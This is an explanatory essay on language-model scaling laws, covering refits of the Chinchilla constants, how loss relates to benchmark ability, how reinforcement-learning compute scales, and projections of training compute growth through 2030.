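The 30% cut applies only to the reducible part of the loss, and most of the loss is irreducible. At Chinchilla's scale, the formula predicts that ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4%, whereas Kaplan's formula predicts 11%. How much a few per cent matters depends on how it affects the model's abilities, which the formula doesn't predict.

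### How much the constants matter

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce Hoffmann's constants. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the published formula fitted these results badly.

Rounding caused part of the problem. The paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens that difference inflates the data term by about 13%. The rest came from the fitting software, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and so stopped before it had found the best constants. One of Hoffmann's co-authors later confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper reported such a narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision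 would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The table gives the original constants, the new ones, and a fit from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different collection of web text, C4, and assumed α and β were equal. The last two columns follow from the formula for the exponent on compute.

| Fit | E | α | β | Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
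|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% | 91× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 30% | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 34% | 49× |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.869 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 33% | 51× |

The refit is probably closer to the truth. It gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper and with the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas Hoffmann's constants imply about 70. The refit isn't exact, though, since moving both exponents by one standard error, 0.02, changes the compute needed for a halving from 49 times to about 40 or 60.

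Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when the reducible loss is an eighth of today's, and that training compute will grow fourfold a year. Reaching that loss takes about 680,000 times today's compute with Hoffmann's unrounded constants and about 116,000 times with the refit. This sixfold difference in compute changes the forecast by only 1.3 years, from 9.7 years to 8.4.

The value of E can matter much more. Suppose the forecaster is waiting for a total loss of 1.80 on DeepMind's text. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, reaching it takes about 120 times Chinchilla's compute. With the refit, no amount of compute is enough, because the estimated irreducible loss is 1.817, although its standard error of 0.03 means a loss of 1.80 can't be ruled out. Both formulas describe nearly the same training runs and give Chinchilla a loss between 1.9 and 2.0, but they put different limits on how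 far that loss can fall.

### Tests on runs outside the fit

A formula with five adjustable constants will usually fit the training runs researchers used to choose the constants. A better test of the formula is to predict the loss of a much larger run before starting it.

In 2026, Will Held and Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, fitted a scaling law to the smaller models in a series called Delphi. They registered a forecast for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's published description of one of the models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, although it was based on runs that used 300 times less compute.

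An error of 0.2% is small, but less impressive than it sounds because total loss changes so slowly. Using Hoffmann's constants as a rough guide, about 10% more or less compute would change the loss by the same amount. The same models' scores on school mathematics problems were harder to predict than their loss. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that a standard law fitted to the small Delphi models' scores gave a prediction 13 percentage points too low for the largest one.

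The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained models to classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by accelerator collisions. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger models, the biggest with 113 times as much compute. The formula's predictions for these five models were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

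Here too, the percentages make the law look a little better than it is. The measured loss fell by only 3.5% from the smallest of the five models to the largest, and the formula predicted about seven-eighths of that fall. The fit was also consistent with an irreducible loss anywhere from 0 to about 0.2, when the models' losses were near 0.76. So a law can predict loss well across a hundredfold increase in compute and still give very little indication of where improvement ends.

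The constants were very different from those for text. The data exponent was 0.06, and nearly all extra compute was best used for training on more data. A forecaster can't apply Hoffmann's exponents to video, robotics or any other kind of data without measuring them again.

Good predictions also depend on careful small runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The results depended most on how thoroughly they had searched for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they saw no law. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately.

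Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers don't search enough, their small models will fall further short of their best loss than their large ones, which distorts the slope of the scaling law. Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about using small experiments to choose between designs, but warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss itself.

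*Skaling* (2026), which proposes a modified formula, tests the Chinchilla formula on two large sets of training runs. The Chinchilla formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the runs it was fitted to, but its errors were three to six times as large on runs far outside that range as on runs inside it.

### Common errors in fitting

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias in the most widely used method for finding the best model size. Researchers using this method pick a compute budget, train models of several sizes, each with that budget, and plot their losses against the logarithm of size. They fit a parabola to the points and take its lowest point as the best size, then repeat this for other budgets.

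The valley is only roughly a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, it is steeper on one side, which shifts the fitted parabola's lowest point away from the true one even if the data contain no noise. With Hoffmann's constants the error is small, at 0.3% if the models range from half to twice the best size and 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth to 16 times. The error grows when the sizes are not centred on the best one. On the runs that Meta published for Llama 3, the parabola method gave an estimate of the best amount of training text about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole formula did.

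Following that advice would waste 6.5% of the compute in a run of Llama 3's size, or about $1.4 million. That amount matters to the company but hardly affects a forecast, because a developer can be quite wrong about the best model size and still get nearly the best loss.

Forecasts can be wrong if every small run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Model size and the amount of text then always grow together, so fitting the results can't separate their effects on the loss. The fitted constants may match the small runs perfectly but fail to predict the loss of a model trained at a different ratio. Companies often use a different ratio because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

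Outsiders often struggle to check for such problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) shows that a study's conclusions can change with the equation, the training set-up or the fitting method. Of the more than 50 papers it surveys, 45 use a power law, and most leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

### Why the curve might be a power law

A good theory of why loss follows a power law would give forecasters a better reason to extrapolate it. The older theories get the general form right but the exponents wrong. According to Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review*, they often predicted that loss would fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 1 or 1/2. With an exponent of 1/2, ten times as much text would cut the part of the loss that depends on data by 68%, compared with 48% for Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28.

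One newer explanation is geometric. It treats each passage of text as a point in a space where similar passages are close together. In training, the model learns the right prediction at some of these points. For a new passage, it relies on the nearest points it has learned, so its error depends on how far away they are. Ten times as many points make the gaps between them ten times smaller on a line, but only about 21% smaller in ten dimensions, because the points have to fill every direction. In general, with n points in d dimensions, the gaps are proportional to 1/n^(1/d). This is a power law, and its exponent is small because text varies in so many ways.

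Another explanation starts from how often different pieces of knowledge are useful. Suppose the k-th most commonly useful piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model with room for n pieces does best to learn the n most common. Its remaining loss comes from the rest, and the sum of 1/k^(1+a) over every k above n is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. A smooth curve can therefore be the total of many separate steps, with the model learning one piece at each step.

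Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* instead explains the exponent through the network's internal structure. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. It has to represent many more features than the list has places for, so the features interfere with one another, which adds a loss proportional to 1/width. The model's layers work mainly by averaging out errors, which adds a loss proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so doubling both width and depth takes eight times the parameters and halves these losses. This corresponds to an exponent of 1/3, close to the measured α values of 0.34 and 0.35.

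That match is encouraging, but several theories can predict the same exponent for different reasons, and they lead to different expectations. If the slope comes from the network's design, it should stay the same until the design changes. If it comes from how often different pieces of knowledge are useful, it could change once the model has learned the common pieces, if the frequencies of the rarer ones follow another pattern. Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), says that the theories accounted for the power law but not for the level at which error stops falling, which matters most for a distant forecast.

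### Why no fit guarantees the next order of magnitude

A curve can look like a perfect power law and then change slope. Caballero and colleagues work with formulas that allow for such breaks. With a single quantity x, such as compute, and a single break, a formula of this kind is

L = E + b/x^c × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(gf)

Here d is where the break occurs, f is how gradual it is and g is how much the slope changes. When x is far below d, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law with exponent c. When x is far above d, the exponent is c − g. If all of a researcher's runs are far below the break, they contain practically no information about d or g, so no statistical method can recover them. The reported margin of error won't account for a possible break either, because the researcher calculates it assuming that the ordinary power law is right.

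Results already depart slightly from the simple formula. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their best results curved slightly, so lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the data led to different predictions. They left this curvature out of their fits. The formula fails at the extremes. With no training text, it gives an infinite loss, whereas a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. It also assumes that every token is new, so it doesn't apply when a developer runs out of text and must repeat it.

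Successful forecasts are good evidence that the scaling trend has no sharp break within the range tested. The Delphi forecast covers runs up to 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3's largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 400 times more, so evidence about frontier models has to come from the companies' own loss curves.

Those curves are harder to interpret, because a scaling law describes the effect of changing the amount of compute while keeping everything else the same. The Delphi team could do that, but companies change the text, the network design and the training method between models, and each change can alter all five constants. The fitted law is a good guide to a tenfold larger run with the same method and enough new text, but forecasts of AGI usually look several orders of magnitude ahead, over years in which the method will certainly change.

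## Does better prediction of text become general ability?

Developers can predict a larger model's loss to within a fraction of a per cent. But the loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any given skill, so learning a whole skill can change the loss by less than the error in the prediction.

Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that gives the right answers a probability of about 5% has a loss of 3 on those tokens, and a model that gives them about 90% has a loss of 0.1. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by only 0.0029. If the total loss is about 2, this is 0.15%, which is smaller than the error in the Delphi forecast. A loss forecast as accurate as Delphi's would therefore not show whether the model could add.

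In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how much information average loss leaves out. They trained a small neural network to forecast language models' scores on 66 tasks. For each model, the network received the scores from the first fifth of training and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score, was off by 3.56 points, even though it used each model's true future loss.

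Most of that gain came from the early scores. On the ten main tasks, a version of the network given no losses had an average error of about 2.1 points, and adding the token probabilities reduced it to 1.8. A version given the average loss instead of the token probabilities did worse on eight of the ten tasks than the version given no losses. So the average loss may add very little if you already know how a model's scores have been changing. The largest models in the test had only 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

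### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, meaning skills that small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, every model below a certain size scored at about chance, and models above it did much better. This makes forecasting harder, because the small models' scores give no sign of the later improvement. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

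For example, suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, and the test gives a mark only if all 20 are right. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves the model's loss on these tokens. Real improvement is usually slower, but this keeps the table short. If the loss per token is ℓ, the model produces each right token with probability e^−ℓ and the whole answer with probability e^−20ℓ.

| Compute | Loss per answer token | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
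|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10× | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 100× | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 1,000× | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 10,000× | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about two right. Between the two models, the chance of getting one token right rises by 15 percentage points, about half of its total rise in the table. Someone who saw only these two test scores might still conclude that scaling does nothing for this skill.

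The jump still matters to users, because a computer program with one wrong character often doesn't run. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that researchers could have predicted some of these jumps by measuring something that changes more gradually. They would have needed to measure the loss on the answers themselves, because the loss on ordinary web text barely reflects this gradual change.

Changing the measure does not remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some sudden improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, and a forecaster can't tell in advance whether a jump on a new task would disappear under a different measure.

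### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Forecasts can also fail without sudden jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study that had reported a reliable link between loss and performance. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that followed a simple formula, such as a straight line when plotted against the exponential of the loss. On the others, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

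The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. The 2024 study pretrained some models on a web collection called C4 and others on one called RedPajama. When the researchers measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models appeared to reach good scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, at a higher loss than the C4 models did. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. Small details of the test mattered too. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean law in another, which used more answer choices.

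The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for frontier models. On the reading test BoolQ, for instance, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were all similar, while a set with a wider range did. Scores averaged over many tasks are also much smoother than scores on single tasks. But an average is of limited use if the definition of AGI requires a system to do nearly every task, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does. The date of AGI then depends on the tasks where progress is slowest, and these may be the ones that don't follow a scaling law.

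Loss predicts benchmark scores much better when the training data stay the same. Two models with the same loss then tend to have the same scores, even if one is larger and the other trained on more text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and cite a 2025 finding that it holds across changes in scale, network design and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data do not change. Companies change their data with almost every model, so the correspondence helps researchers running controlled experiments more than it helps outsiders comparing this year's models with last year's.

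A forecaster can also leave loss out and ask what scores developers have managed to reach with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below, which they treat as the practical limit. They fitted it with a curve of this form:

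attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C)

C is the pretraining compute of the base model, and y₀, L, a and β are constants that differ between benchmarks. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic curve, which rises slowly from 0, then steeply, then slowly again towards 1. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable score is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and 42% on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions).

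Zhang and colleagues tested whether such limits last by fitting the curves to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. If a limit had not moved, 2% of the new models should have beaten it. On four of the six benchmarks, no more than about 4% did. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so models could reach higher scores with the same pretraining compute.

The test is easier than it looks, because the periods were mostly three months long and Zhang and colleagues compared them only at levels of compute that both periods had covered. They tested whether the curve is stable over time, but a forecaster would also want to know whether it holds for a model with ten times more compute than any before it. Accounting for compute also improved the predictions only modestly. The curves missed the intended 98% by 2.2 points on average, while a flat limit that ignored compute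 missed by 3.6.

Their comparison of base models with post-trained ones is more informative. Base models scored close to the limit reached after post-training on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less, but the limit after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. This fits the idea that pretraining compute determines what a model could do and post-training determines how much of that it does in practice.

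### A single score for general ability

Individual benchmarks soon stop being useful for tracking progress, because once models score close to 100% there is no room left to improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

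C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models slightly above that difficulty from models slightly below it. A computer estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best fit all the published scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have α = 1. If a model scores 88% on the easier one, its capability is 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, since σ(2) = 0.88. If it scores 27% on the harder one, its capability is 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, since σ(−1) = 0.27. The benchmarks are therefore 3 units apart in difficulty. A newer model that scores 88% on the harder benchmark is 3 units more capable than the first model, and we can infer this even if nobody ran the newer model on the easier benchmark. The ECI can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 that shares no benchmarks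 with it, provided that enough models in between were tested on both old and new benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the current scale, but that doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

Lewis's more serious objection is that the gaps between scores have no natural meaning either. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same change in temperature as a rise from 30°C to 40°C, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same amount of progress as going from 140 to 150. The two gaps are equal only because the ECI assumes a logistic curve. Other curves would fit the benchmark scores about as well but space the models differently.

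Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since replacing each ECI score with the model's rank would give much the same chart. The bigger problem is that people design benchmarks around current models, so that today's best systems get some of each benchmark right and some of it wrong. If AI progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower band of ability, scores might keep rising steadily. The formula can separate changes in the models from changes in the benchmarks only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data show which models are better but not by how much.

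If ECI scores have risen along a fairly straight line for years, a forecaster can still extrapolate them without knowing what a point means. But the extrapolation assumes that the next 30 points will be as hard to gain as the last 30, and the way the index is constructed doesn't guarantee this.

### Same loss, different ability

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper, compared loss and ability for a series of well-known models. His comparison is the clearest evidence that loss does not determine ability. The table gives figures from Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

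| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, so its figures are not comparable with Anthropic's.)

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. The main difference is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan's practical concern was a proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

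The same table also contains evidence that lower loss improves scores. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and its score was 10 points higher. Better pretraining helped, although reinforcement learning helped more over this period.

The scores of Anthropic's 2026 models track their losses more closely. Between Fable 5 in June and an unreleased model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an unreleased model from August scored 1.6 points lower than Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243). We also can't attribute the whole 16-point rise to pretraining, because Anthropic presumably improved its reinforcement learning during the same months.

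The scores are not perfectly comparable across companies, because Anthropic ran its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public settings. That difference in settings can't explain the differences among OpenAI's models. A reasoning model such as o1 uses far more compute for each answer, and the table does not separate what o1 learned in training from what it gains by thinking for longer.

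A model can also have a high loss and still be capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. More realistically, Kaplan points out that a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model.

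### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

If reinforcement learning adds ability that loss does not capture, overall progress should have sped up when companies began using it heavily. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That date is slightly early for reinforcement learning to be the cause, because OpenAI did not announce o1 until September 2024. However, the best-fitting date for a change of slope is rarely exact.

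Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later tested the idea on four measures: the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

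WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which is unlike the conditions companies have trained them for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that did accelerate cover mainly programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning best. The speed-up may be much smaller in work such as legal advice or management, where there is no automatic way to check an answer. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the use of more compute when answering all arrived within a few months, so the data can't show which caused the speed-up.

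It is also unclear whether the faster pace can last. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in its use of compute. In this view, progress would return to the old rate once reinforcement learning had caught up, and the acceleration would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

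### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

The pairs in Kaplan's table cover the change from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models, which each company can make only once. Ivanov looked at what happened afterwards, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026.

Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all of it newer than the models' training data. A linear formula then predicted each finished model's ECI score from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

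ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c is the yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well, and it came out at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose at 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%).

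On these figures, about half of recent progress would have continued even if pretraining had stopped improving. Reinforcement learning shouldn't get credit for all of that half, because the date in the formula stands for everything except loss that changed over those 18 months. That could include better-chosen training data, longer reasoning and more practice on the kinds of question that appear in benchmarks. The two rates also come from different calculations, one using all 19 models and the other only the best at each date, so 52% is a comparison of speeds, not an exact share.

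The result depended little on which kind of text Ivanov used to measure loss. This is reassuring, because critics had complained that OpenAI's published losses come from code, which companies have increasingly used to train their models. This result contrasts with the reversals that Lourie, Hu and Cho found, perhaps because Ivanov's models differ so much in overall quality that the choice of text matters less.

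Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. There is some reason to expect the relation to vary over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, but the ECI has not sped up nearly as much.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

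If half of progress comes from outside pretraining, forecasters need something like a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large attempt, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. It followed this curve:

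R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

If B is 1, a model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning has made half of its total gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times. Under the pretraining laws, by contrast, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss.

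Like the laws for pretraining, the curve predicts results well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of one run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. The ceiling depends on the method. Calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes, such as the order in which the model saw the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

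The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems, so this ceiling is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The experiment reused about 53,000 problems, but a company can add new ones, and Anthropic trains its models in thousands of different environments. The experiment shows that more compute without new problems soon stops helping, but not how the ceiling changes as developers add harder or more varied problems.

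In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a gloomier conclusion from the companies' own charts. He compares using more compute for a reasoning model's reinforcement learning during training with using more for inference, which means letting the finished model think for longer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

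On a logarithmic scale, performance improves half as steeply with more reinforcement learning as with more inference, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A chart for o3 supports this, showing its score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Ord then makes a rougher comparison with pretraining. Earlier studies estimated that 100 times more training compute, about the gap between one numbered GPT model and the next, improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This figure is very sensitive to the estimates behind it. If the ratio were 1.5 instead of 2, it would be about 30,000.

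Scaling up reinforcement learning has been cheap so far because companies started from almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In Ord's illustration, if a company spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. If it already spends the same on both, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to spending equally on both, and that one or two more cheap jumps remained.

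Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that Ord has very little data on reinforcement learning and that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of thinking. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of Ord's paper, says that thinking for longer helps a model only up to a plateau, and that the main purpose of reinforcement learning may be to raise that plateau. If so, it is misleading to ask how much extra thinking would match a given amount of reinforcement learning.

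Ord suggests that reinforcement learning scales badly because it provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as predicting text. But if a method is always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve on a logarithmic chart is further to the right with the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if the method became less efficient as training went on.

Ord replied that most of the benefit still comes from making longer thinking worthwhile, so users keep paying for it with every answer. Ord also accepted that one sentence in the conclusion about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence was too strong. Progress has continued since. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on the AECI in November 2026, 27 points above o3. But its loss was also much lower than o3's, 0.761 against 0.902, so the improvement does not refute Ord's estimate of what reinforcement learning achieves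 by itself.

### Does reinforcement learning need a strong base model?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the methods developers apply are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict. If this is right, how much reinforcement learning helps depends on how good the base model is, and a company that stopped improving its pretraining would eventually gain less and less from reinforcement learning.

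The way these methods work gives some support to this. Khatri and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 16 times and compared each attempt's reward with the average. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16. One that solves it once in 10 attempts has an 81% chance. The stronger model can therefore learn from many problems that the weaker one would learn almost nothing from.

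The experiments support this. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and it reached a higher ceiling than their 8-billion-parameter model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Scout matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In the curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted, the best scores after post-training also rise with the compute used to train the base model.

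None of this shows that the base model sets a fixed limit. Once a model can solve easier problems, it begins to solve harder ones occasionally, and it can learn from those successes. With a good enough series of problems, a modest base model might improve a great deal. Llama 4 Scout also differs from the smaller model in design and pretraining data as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of better text prediction. The safest reading for a forecaster is that the two kinds of training multiply each other's effects to some extent. A forecast that adds up separate estimates of their gains will be too low if both keep improving, and too high if one stalls.

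## How long can training compute keep growing?

Since 2020, the compute that developers use to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a range of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At the fivefold rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

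The growth comes from using more chips, using faster chips and training for longer. In data going back to 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run rose 1.69-fold a year, the speed of the chips 1.41-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. (Growth rates multiply, so these shares come from their logarithms.)

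Longer runs can't contribute for much longer. A company that waits before starting a run can use better methods and chips, so a very long run is partly wasted. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, which together make 4.05-fold. For a run that must finish on a fixed date, the result is then proportional to

t / 4.05^t

where t is the length of the run in years. This is highest at t = 1/ln(4.05), or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this length around 2027. Since 2020 they have grown about 1.4-fold a year in length, so without that contribution fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies add chips faster.

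### A projection to 2030

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run in mid-2030 will use 5⁵ = 3,125 times as much as Grok 4, or 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Fourfold growth gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and sixfold growth gives 4 × 10³⁰.

The starting point is uncertain too. On this trend, a company should have trained a model with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. No company has disclosed such a run, and Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on the leading closed models have been limited since early 2025. If Grok 4 still holds the record and fivefold annual growth resumes now, the projection for mid-2030 is 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about a tenth of the first projection.

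### One run and a whole company

A company's total compute also has to cover experiments, smaller models and answering users. OpenAI ended 2025 with data centres drawing 1.9 gigawatts (GW), which Epoch AI equates to 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, or 40 times Grok 4's training compute.

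The two quantities can therefore grow at different rates. A company can train a much larger model without buying more chips if it is willing to run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. This works only until the training run uses most of its chips, and running fewer experiments probably slows progress in methods.

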